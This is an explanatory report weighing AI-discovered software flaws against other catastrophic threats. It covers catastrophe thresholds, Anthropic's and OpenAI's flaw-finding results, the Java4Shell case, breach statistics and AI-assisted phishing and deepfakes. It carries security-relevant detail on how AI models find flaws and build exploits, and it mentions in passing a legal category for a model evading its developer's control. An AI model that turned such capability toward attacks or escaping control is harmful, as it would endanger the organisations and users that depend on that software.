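# How Much AI-Discovered Software Flaws Add to Catastrophic Risk, Compared with Other Threats

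## What is being compared, and what counts as a catastrophe?

AI systems now search computer programs for security flaws, and they find serious ones in widely used software faster than people can fix them. A software flaw, or vulnerability, is an error that lets someone make the program do things its owner did not allow. Banks, hospitals, power companies and governments run much of the same software, so a single flaw can expose all of them at once. Many people who work on AI safety and computer security fear that so many flaws could lead to a catastrophe. But an attacker could also cause one without a software flaw, for example by tricking an employee into handing over a password, bribing officials, discrediting an election or releasing a pathogen. How much the newly found flaws add to the total danger depends on what they are compared with and how large a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe.

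### The basic terms

Finding a flaw does no harm by itself. To use it, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate tasks that require different skills. According to the study, the leading AI models of 2025 were already strong at finding flaws but still weak at writing exploits, and the big improvement in exploits came in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

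A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. After learning of the flaw, the maker usually writes a patch, an update that fixes it. Writing the patch takes time, and users then take more time to install it. A patch protects only the machines that have it, so attackers can still use a flaw long after the maker has announced the fix.

Exploits also differ enormously in power. Halstead and Righetti reserve the term "elite exploit" for one that remotely takes control of software used on more than ten million systems, with no action by the user. They care about this class because of worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves.

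An entry route is the way an attacker first gets into an organisation's systems. Examples include a software flaw, a stolen password and social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, money or information. Social engineering is easy to confuse with an attack on institutions because both work through people. An attack on institutions is an attempt to corrupt, capture, mislead or discredit the bodies through which a society decides and acts, such as courts, parliaments, election offices and the press. A thief who phones a help desk and pretends to be a locked-out employee is using social engineering, and the institution keeps working afterwards. Someone who spends years placing loyal people in an election office is attacking an institution, and may never touch a computer.

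The last term, operational capacity, means the people, money, time, access and coordination that an attacker can bring to one operation. Halstead and Righetti use a five-level scale from the research institute RAND and add rough estimates of how many actors worldwide reach each level but no higher.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples | Estimated number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
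| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| 2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
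| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The head counts come from a survey of about twenty people, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but they fall steeply at higher levels. Tens of thousands of actors could attempt a disaster that takes only a level 2 operation, while only a few dozen, nearly all of them states, could attempt one that takes level 4. The upper levels also include human spies, physical operations, legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Money can buy these only slowly or not at all, and a model that finds flaws does not by itself provide them.

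### Three comparisons that people confuse

Arguments about AI and hacking slide between three comparisons, often within one paragraph.

Some people compare entry routes, asking whether attackers get in more often through software flaws or by deceiving employees. Investigators can answer this by counting past break-ins. But most break-ins are ordinary crime, so the count would not show whether a route that accounts for a small share of all cases accounts for most of the very bad ones.

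Others compare disaster scenarios, such as a worm that wipes data around the world and a blackout across a power grid. Getting in is only one of several steps in these attacks, and the hardest step to achieve is the bottleneck that limits how often they happen. Halstead and Righetti judge that for worms the bottleneck is the elite exploit, whereas espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of abilities. A new supply of flaws could therefore matter a great deal for one scenario and rather little for another, even with the same attackers and software.

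The widest comparison is between whole fields of threat: cyberattacks, the capture of institutions, and biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the malicious uses of AI in roughly this way, with separate chapters on cyberattacks, on influence and manipulation, and on biological and chemical risks. It puts the loss of human control over AI under a different heading, malfunctions. These fields overlap. In 2015 China broke into the US Office of Personnel Management and obtained security-clearance data on millions of Americans, a cyberattack that harmed the state's ability to keep secrets and protect its staff. Halstead and Righetti mention the case as an example of geopolitical harm, which they leave out of their estimates because it is so hard to price.

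Evidence for one of these comparisons does not settle another. For example, finding that attackers usually break in by deceiving employees would not show that social engineering is the likelier cause of a catastrophe, much less that attacks on institutions are more dangerous than attacks on software. Likewise, proof that worms are limited mainly by the supply of software flaws would not show that cyberattacks deserve more worry than engineered pandemics.

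### How bad is catastrophic?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a numerical threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes it as a pared-back successor to a bill Newsom vetoed the year before. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

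Under the text as enacted, which the archive entry AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things in it:

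- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight narrows the definition a lot. On a plain reading, a criminal who directs a model step by step as it helps build a worm falls outside the definition, even if the worm destroys $5 billion of property. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions that determine which models and companies fall under the law. The required review does not include the $1 billion figure.

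OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company says it set the bar high on purpose, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy regulators, defines risk to include single incidents with more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses, which is close to the Californian wording. The company notes in the second document that its other framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and the financial threshold in that framework is at least 200 times higher.

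The higher figure may change, because OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework. The company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Unlike the higher figure, the "Critical" threshold describes what a model can do. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. How much damage follows depends on who can use such a model and what defenders do in the meantime.

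Writers on existential risk, such as the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, use a far higher threshold than any of these. They mean an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. A loss of $300 billion, which is enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, is well under one per cent of annual world output, and people would recover from it.

The definitions differ in the kinds of harm they count as well as in how much harm they require. SB 53 counts damage to property, tangible or intangible. Halstead and Righetti count economic damage, including lost revenue and reduced consumption, and leave out health and politics. A corrupted court or a stolen election may destroy no property and injure nobody, so any threshold in dollars or casualties ranks attacks on institutions near the bottom before anyone has looked at the evidence. Such attacks can still rank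 among the most severe catastrophes if they lead to a permanent worldwide tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

### Why the threshold changes the ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how much a ranking can depend on the threshold. It has three threats, each with a fixed pattern of losses.

| Threat | Pattern of losses | Yearly chance of an incident above $1 billion | Yearly chance of an incident above $100 billion | Average loss per year |
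|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks of malicious software | 20% chance each year of a $2 billion loss | 20% | 0% | $0.4 billion |
| A rare, very large disaster | 0.5% chance each year of a $400 billion loss | 0.5% | 0.5% | $2 billion |
| Everyday fraud | 10,000 cases a year of $1 million each | 0% | 0% | $10 billion |

At California's threshold, software outbreaks rank first, forty times as likely as the rare disaster. At a $100 billion threshold, no software outbreak counts. Fraud doesn't count at either threshold because no single case is large enough, yet it costs more in an average year than the other two threats combined. A regulator who cares about single shocks and an economist who cares about total losses can therefore use the same table and rank the threats in opposite orders.

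Whether real cyberattacks behave like the first row is an empirical question. They would if something, such as backups or the variety of software in use, reliably stopped the damage at a few billion dollars. If a small share of attacks could cause damage without such a limit, cyberattacks would still appear in the ranking at much higher thresholds.

### Marginal contribution

The risk that AI-discovered flaws add is their marginal contribution, or how much the total risk would fall if those flaws were gone and everything else stayed the same.

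Suppose a certain disaster needs both a usable flaw and a team capable of running the operation. In a given year a flaw is available with probability 0.5 and a capable team with probability 0.02, and the two are independent. The risk is then

0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1% a year.

Removing either the flaws or the teams would reduce the risk to zero. Each factor therefore has a marginal contribution of 100% of the risk, and the two shares add up to 200%. The total exceeds 100% because the disaster needs both factors at once. It is therefore correct to say that flaws are responsible for the whole risk, and equally correct to say the same about teams.

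The two factors differ in how much each could still raise the risk. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the supply of flaws can only double, from 0.5 to 1, which would double the risk to 2%. Any further flaws would add nothing. The supply of teams could rise from 0.02 to 1, which would raise the risk fiftyfold, to 50%, so the team is the bottleneck in this example. Small increases in either factor have the same effect, since 10% more flaws or 10% more teams would raise the risk by a tenth.

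The conclusion reverses with different numbers. If the disaster requires an elite exploit that is available with probability 0.01, while willing and able teams are common, better flaw-finding could multiply the risk by up to 100. Much of the disagreement about AI-found flaws is about whether the exploits or the teams are scarcer, and the answer may well differ from one disaster to the next.

Entry routes behave in the opposite way, because an attacker needs only one of them. If the team stays at 0.02 and the flaw at 0.5, but the team also has a 0.6 chance of getting in by deceiving an employee, it gets in with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8, and the risk is 1.6%. Removing every flaw cuts the risk to 1.2%, a fall of a quarter. Making every employee impossible to deceive cuts it to 1%, a fall of three eighths. These shares add up to less than 100% because an attacker who loses one route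 may still get in by the other, so fixing flaws reduces the risk less when employees can still be deceived.

The weakest point in these calculations is the assumption that everything else stays the same. Halstead and Righetti also make it when they estimate how much worm damage would rise if AI helped many more hackers write elite exploits. The assumption may not hold. Capable teams tend to find software flaws themselves, and if they succeed nine times out of ten, a free supply from AI raises the risk in the first example only from 1.8% to 2%. But a model that can find flaws may also be able to plan and run much of the operation. If such a model doubled the supply of both flaws and capable teams, the original 1% risk would become 4%.

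## What flaws has AI found, and how serious are they?

In late 2024, an AI system made news by finding one unknown flaw in working software. By November 2026, Anthropic's models alone had found almost 38,000 possible flaws. Most of those that people have checked are real errors, but it is much less certain how many would help an attacker do serious damage.

### From Big Sleep to Claude Mythos Preview

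Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google was running in a controlled research exercise, found the 2024 flaw. According to the website Live in the Future, Google's John Hultquist later called the discovery "the watershed moment" because it proved that AI could find such a flaw. Meanwhile, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was running the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. Entrants built systems that search open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) for flaws and repair them without human help. The finalists' systems found some real flaws as well as ones the organisers had planted for the contest.

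AI began finding far more flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software. Six weeks later, Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the usual scale. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 errors in its own systems and graded 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

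Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000 because Anthropic gave mostly totals and a few examples. It was following the software industry's convention of keeping a new flaw secret for about 90 days so that users have time to update.

Anthropic reported that its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. By 22 May, human reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. If the unchecked ones are confirmed at the same rate, the scan found about 3,900 high or critical flaws. One was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 high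 or critical flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has tracked the later totals. His figures, published in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), come from Anthropic's public ledger of the open-source scan. The table also includes Anthropic's own count of fixes for May.

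| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws, all severities | Share of checked flaws that Anthropic counts as real | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 90.8% | 75 (high or critical only) |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 91.4% | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 94.2% | 217 |

Between September and November the list grew by almost 12,000 entries, while the count of fixes rose by 15. Garrity calls the numbers damning, but the count of fixes is surely too low. He has found 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws (each entry has a "CVE" number) that trace back to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Anthropic also updates the ledger only occasionally. By November it had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, many of which other people may already have fixed. Even if all the duplicates and all 442 catalogued flaws were fixed, more than nine tenths of the list would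 still be open or unaccounted for.

### How AI-found flaws differ from the rest

A flaw in a widely used program may only let an attacker crash it, or it may give the attacker control of the machine. The most detailed comparison of AI-discovered flaws with others is *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. The group separated the flaws that AI had probably discovered from the others in data on published flaws and known attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main results. The ratings are Google's, and the third row is what remains after the first two.

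| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Higher than medium | about 3% | about 3% |
| Allows remote code execution | 50% | 26% |

Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. It is usually the most valuable capability an attacker can gain from a flaw, and AI-found flaws allow it about twice as often as other flaws. However, Google's risk ratings for the two groups differ only in the shares rated low and medium. The share rated above medium is about the same in both.

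The comparison may reflect where people point AI more than what AI is good at. Google itself thinks this explains much of the result, since research teams use their AI agents on critical infrastructure and on the parts of programs that control access. A human team that searched only those places would also find many serious flaws. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give people and AI the same code and compare what each found.

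The sample is also incomplete. Google warns that public data undercount AI's discoveries, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). The catalogue has no standard label for them, and cloud companies often repair their own systems without creating an entry. Companies probably also have more reason to advertise an AI's impressive finds than its trivial ones, which would make AI-found flaws look more serious than they are.

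There is some reason to think that the flaws AI has found differ from the ones criminals want. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports that VulnCheck listed nearly 500 flaws as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. A third of them were in content management systems, the software that people use to run websites, and another 68 were in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. Google found almost the same share for edge and security devices, at 14% of the flaws that attackers used. Anthropic's scan, by contrast, mainly covered the open-source code that other programs are built on.

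But attackers do use AI-found flaws. In the same half-year, VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, and attackers had used 14 of them. That is 1.3%, roughly the rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be as low as 0.7% or as high as 2%, so it may differ moderately from the rate for all flaws, but not hugely.

In an early case, an AI agent from the firm Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which lets staff and technicians connect to company computers remotely. BeyondTrust announced the flaw in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of the announcement and five more groups within a week. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software. Defenders had used the AI to find the flaw, and the attackers followed the public announcement. Google calls such cases an early indicator and does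 not yet see a trend.

Google reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first.

### The Java flaw of November 2026

In October 2026 the security start-up Calif told Oracle, the company behind the programming language Java, about a flaw that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Researchers named it Java4Shell. Oracle released a patch on 17 November and rated the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10. The same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organisations to install the patch immediately, starting with systems that face the internet. It also asked them to look for copies of Java inside products bought from other companies. South Korea gave similar advice,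 according to CNA's *US, South Korea advise users to urgently fix flaws in Java* (2026).

Calif used GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI built for security research. According to Calif's account in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026), its researcher Quang Luong needed one hour to find the flaw and two more to develop the first working exploit. The AI cost less than $200, which would fit even the lowest budget on RAND's scale.

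A hobbyist would find the skill harder to match. Luong was already an expert, and he came across the flaw while developing an exploit for a phone. The three hours and $200 also exclude his pay and any work he had done before that point. They show how cheaply a specialist with a strong model can now make such a discovery, but not that a hobbyist could repeat it.

About 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) quotes Calif's Bruce Dang as saying, "Java is basically critical infrastructure." A month earlier, researchers had used models from OpenAI and Google to find two flaws in PHP, a language used by about 70% of websites. Before the Java announcement, Calif worked with government agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), and Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped coordinate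 the fixes. Calif also withheld its exploits for particular products to give users time to update.

Far fewer systems were open to attack than the share of companies using Java would suggest. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) reports that the flaw affects only newer versions of Java on certain recent server processors, and that it is much harder to exploit than its reputation suggests. Calif agreed that no universal exploit exists, because each system may need different steps. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) found attempted attacks but no confirmed successes by 19 November. CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation on 30 November.

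The Java4Shell exploits therefore fall short of Halstead and Righetti's elite class only in reach so far. An exploit that works on one product may not work on another, and a worm would need one that works on millions of machines.

### Why a count of flaws is a poor measure of risk

In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, published on 2 November 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted a social-media comment that 3% of all the critical flaws in recorded history had been revealed in the previous month. He added, "It is a new world out there." The comment gave no source, but official totals show that companies and researchers published 10,740 flaws in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January.

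AI is responsible for an unknown part of this growth. Submissions to the US government's flaw database had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. The 442 catalogue entries that Garrity credits to Anthropic are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 by early November. The flaws that AI finds today usually existed already, and finding them does not increase the total number in the world. One of Schneier's readers argued that people were now closing old holes at the fastest pace in history, which would make a high count good news. That is too optimistic, because many of Anthropic's findings are still open. The danger rises if attackers learn of a flaw before users have installed the fix.

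Severity grades can also be unreliable. Mythos Preview graded 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical, but reviewers upheld that grade for only 62.4% of those they checked. Maintainers can be harsher. The team behind curl, a data-transfer program used in many other products, received 34 published reports from Anthropic's later scanning service. It rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Standard scores also don't account for how many people use a program. Java4Shell scores 8.1, which is high but not critical, while a flaw in an obscure program can score 10.

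Counting the same flaw twice inflates the totals further. Anthropic's ledger showed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. But *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) describes a security vendor's study in which AI tools that check code produced lists of findings that barely overlapped. Either many of the findings were wrong, or each tool found a different part of a very large supply of flaws. The second would be worse, because defenders who fixed everything their own tool found would still leave many flaws for an attacker using a different tool.

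A real and severe flaw may still be useless to an attacker if other defences stand in the way. Early critics of Mythos Preview doubted that its exploits would work against software as people actually run it, because some of its tests ran with protections removed. Mozilla's 271 fixes and the outside reviews have since shown that the model finds real flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Neither result shows how many of the flaws would get past the defences of a well-run company.

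The Java case comes closer to an answer, though it involved a different model and an expert directing it. Silverman (2026) reports in *How Java4Shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* that the researchers took control of default test installations of several widely used business products. So an exploit developed with AI can work on products in their default settings. But a test installation lacks the monitoring and extra barriers that a careful company would add.

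Attackers ignore nearly all flaws, which is the biggest reason for caution about the totals. Google saw attacks on 0.23% of the flaws published in the first eight months of 2026, and Garrity has found attacks on two of Anthropic's 442. The share depends on who keeps the list, but exploited flaws are a small minority whether one uses Google's count of 141 in eight months or VulnCheck's count of nearly 500 in six.

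Attackers are also selective. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, explained the company's "high risk" rating in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). A flaw gets this rating if attackers can use it to do notable direct harm without a major obstacle, and can usually do so reliably and on a wide scale. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts such flaws at 3% of the total in August. Attackers used 75 of these high-risk flaws from January to August, more than half of the 141 on Google's list.

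By a rough calculation, a high-risk flaw was about forty times as likely to be used in an attack as any other. If one in 431 flaws was exploited, Google's 141 exploited flaws came from about 61,000. If 3% of those were high-risk, there were about 1,800 high-risk flaws, and attackers used 75 of them, or 4%. They used about 0.1% of the rest. At those rates, an extra thousand low-risk flaws would add less danger than an extra thirty high-risk ones. Monthly publications of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. This rise is more worrying than the overall doubling, although Google attributes it to more companies reporting such flaws and some publishing many at once.

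The low share of exploited flaws is only partly reassuring. Attacks take time to appear. In the first half of 2026, the median flaw on VulnCheck's list was added 80 days after publication, so there had been little time for attacks on many of the summer's discoveries to appear. Some attacks also go undetected. And the number of exploited flaws is rising, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Google attributes most of the increase to flaws that already had a patch, and suspects that attackers are using AI to work out what the patches fix.

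A catastrophe might need only one flaw of the right kind. Even a rate of one in 431 would not be reassuring if a worm could use that one flaw to spread worldwide, and a low average is almost no guide to how often such a flaw appears.

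## Do attackers get in through software flaws or through people?

In two of the most widely cited studies of break-ins, attackers got in through software flaws in just under a third of cases, more than through any other single route. Deceived employees and stolen passwords together accounted for roughly as many cases, and for far more when the target was a cloud service.

### Verizon's count

The larger study is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the nineteenth annual edition from Verizon, an American telecoms company. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, gave Verizon anonymised case records. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone obtained data without permission, so an attack that only takes a website offline is excluded.

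To work out how attackers first got in, Verizon excluded breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their access. Attackers used a software flaw in 31% of the remaining 19,905 breaches, phishing in 16%, stolen credentials such as passwords in 13% and pretexting in 6%. Phishing messages trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Pretexting means winning someone's trust with an invented story, often over the phone. A year earlier, flaws accounted for 20% and stolen credentials for 22%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

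Part of that shift comes from a change in categories. Pretexting is a new category, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* estimates that adding it lowered the share for stolen credentials by at least a couple of percentage points. Software flaws would still clearly rank first under the old categories.

Verizon also found that people played some part in 62% of breaches. This figure can overlap with the 31%, which covers only the first step of an attack. For example, if an attacker enters through a flaw in a firewall and then uses an employee's stolen password to reach the payroll system, the breach counts towards both. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers misused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began that way.

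The 62% also covers much more than deception. According to DomainTools, the previous year's edition found misuse of credentials in 32% of breaches, deception or similar pressure in 23%, errors in 14% and contact with malicious software in 7%, with some breaches in more than one group. The human total therefore includes errors that involve no attacker, such as a clerk emailing a file to the wrong address.

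All these breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the rise from 20% to 31% came before Claude Mythos Preview and the other models of 2026. Verizon mainly blames slow patching at a time when organisations had more serious flaws to fix. Older AI tools may have helped some attackers, but the figures don't measure the effect of the many flaws AI has found since.

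### Mandiant's cases

Mandiant, a Google company that organisations call in after a break-in, publishes a yearly study of its cases. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, and its percentages cover only cases in which investigators identified the entry route. SecurityWeek gives the separate figures for cloud services, where customers keep data and run programs on another company's computers. The deception row combines phishing and pretexting for Verizon, and email and voice phishing for Mandiant.

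| Entry route | Verizon, all cases | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Deception by message or phone | 22% | 17% | 38% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |

The two studies report nearly the same share of break-ins through software flaws for the latest year, but different trends. Flaws have been the most common way in on Mandiant's list for six years running, and their share barely moved from 33% in 2024, while Verizon's figure rose by half. The mix of victims may explain the different trends. Verizon's data includes more than 7,000 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, where flaws accounted for only 26%, whereas Mandiant tends to work for larger organisations with more serious break-ins. Flaws may have become a common way into Mandiant's clients before they became one across Verizon's wider sample.

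In the cloud cases, flaws drop from first place in the table to last. The provider usually fixes flaws in the software, so a customer's login is often the easier target. Companies that move their systems to the cloud may therefore face fewer attacks through flaws and more through their staff.

In another 10% of Mandiant's cases, the attacker took over access that a different group had already gained. For ransomware, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, the share was 30%, compared with 27% for software flaws. The first group most often got in through malicious advertisements or compromised websites, so this category includes some attacks that began with deception. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time between the first break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Criminals who can get access from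 a specialist this quickly have less need to find flaws or deceive employees themselves.

Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, also writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions stem from "fundamental human and systemic failures", although exploits top his own list of entry routes. The two statements are consistent if failing to install a patch counts as a human failure. But then almost every break-in is a human failure, and the phrase doesn't help compare entry routes.

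### Large incidents have begun both ways

Some of the best-known incidents of the past decade began with a flaw, and others with a password or a deceived employee.

| Incident | How the attackers got in | Published loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | A flaw in the web software Apache Struts, for which a patch existed | At least $575 million in a settlement with US authorities |
| MOVEit, 2023 | A zero-day in a file-transfer program | No agreed total; more than 2,700 organisations affected |
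| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A stolen password | $4.4 million ransom, about half of it later recovered |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Stolen credentials | About $3.1 billion in 2024 for its owner, UnitedHealth |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | Impersonation, partly through another company | About £300 million in lost profit, before insurance |

These five cases show that an attacker can cause a loss of more than $1 billion without using a software flaw to get in. But five famous cases are no basis for an average, and their loss figures cover different things. Colonial's figure is only the ransom and leaves out the fuel shortages that followed when the company shut its pipeline, while UnitedHealth's covers both its response and its lost business.

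The heads of Colonial and UnitedHealth told Congress that the accounts the attackers used required only a password. Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled a large share of American medical bills, so its shutdown left hospitals and pharmacies across the country unpaid. The size of the loss depended much more on the company's role in medical billing than on how the attackers got in.

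Attackers got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer on 17 April 2025 by posing as a particular person whose details they had. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the company's chairman, Archie Norman, called it "sophisticated impersonation". He said that about 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. The company noticed the attack two days after it began and shut down many of its own systems as a defence. It lost about £10 million of profit for each week without online sales.

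Norman's estimate of £300 million was fairly accurate. Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) shows that adjusted profit fell by £210 million, even with £100 million of insurance money. Without the insurance, it would have fallen by about £310 million, though higher taxes and other costs also contributed to the fall. The accounts separately list another £131.3 million of costs from the incident.

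The criminal group Cl0p used one zero-day in MOVEit to attack a large number of organisations within days. An attacker who deceives a help desk normally gets into one company and has to start again for the next, unless that company has access to many others' systems. In breach statistics, a single flaw can add thousands of cases to a year's total if each victim counts as a separate breach.

### XZ Utils: deceiving a person in order to plant a flaw

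An attacker can also use people to create a flaw. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free compression program. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the program. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, pressed its overworked volunteer maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released a version with a hidden back door that would have let its creator take over many Linux servers remotely.

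Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door in March 2024 while investigating why logins on a test machine had slowed by about half a second. It had reached mainly test and early-release versions of Linux, and their makers quickly removed it. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

This case would be hard to classify in a study of entry routes. The later victims would have seen a break-in through software, and none of their employees would have been deceived. But the attacker got the back door into the software by spending more than two years winning a stranger's trust. An attacker who can plant a flaw doesn't need to find one, so AI that finds flaws does little to help this kind of operation. It may hurt the attacker if defenders use it to check new code.

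### What AI has done for attacks on people

AI can write convincing phishing messages. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 by sending emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% both for emails that human experts wrote for each recipient and for emails from an AI system that researched the recipient and wrote the message without help. By these figures, a criminal who switched from crude mass emails to the AI system would get more than four times as many clicks per email. A skilled deceiver would get no more clicks but would save a great deal of time. The groups were small, and a click doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in.

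In Mandiant's cases, email phishing's share of entry routes fell every year, from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while good AI writing became cheap. Kutscher credits better automatic filters and says that attackers moved to phone calls. The falling share does not prove that fewer phishing attacks succeeded, since Mandiant's total caseload may have changed, but it is hard to reconcile with AI-written email giving attackers a large advantage.

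Voice phishing has grown to 11% of Mandiant's cases, second only to software flaws. Verizon found that in companies' own tests, people fell for voice and text lures at a median rate 40% higher than for email, though it had only 35 such test campaigns. Voice cloning, in which AI imitates a particular person's speech, may not explain the growth, because many callers don't need it. In one campaign that Mandiant describes, callers persuaded employees to hand over their login details and approve an application that the attackers controlled. In another, callers posed as employees and asked help-desk staff to reset passwords, which doesn't require copying an employee's voice if the staff have never met that person.

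Cloning matters more when the victim knows the person being imitated. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The deception did not give the criminals access to Arup's systems.

Sources disagree about how common such cases have become. IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", up 56% on the previous year, and that most of these involved deepfake impersonation (faked voices or images of real people) or malicious software made with AI. The study covered breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. Mandiant, by contrast, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Both could be right, because an attacker may use AI for a task that would have succeeded without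 it. IBM's share is also hard to measure, since victims often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a message.

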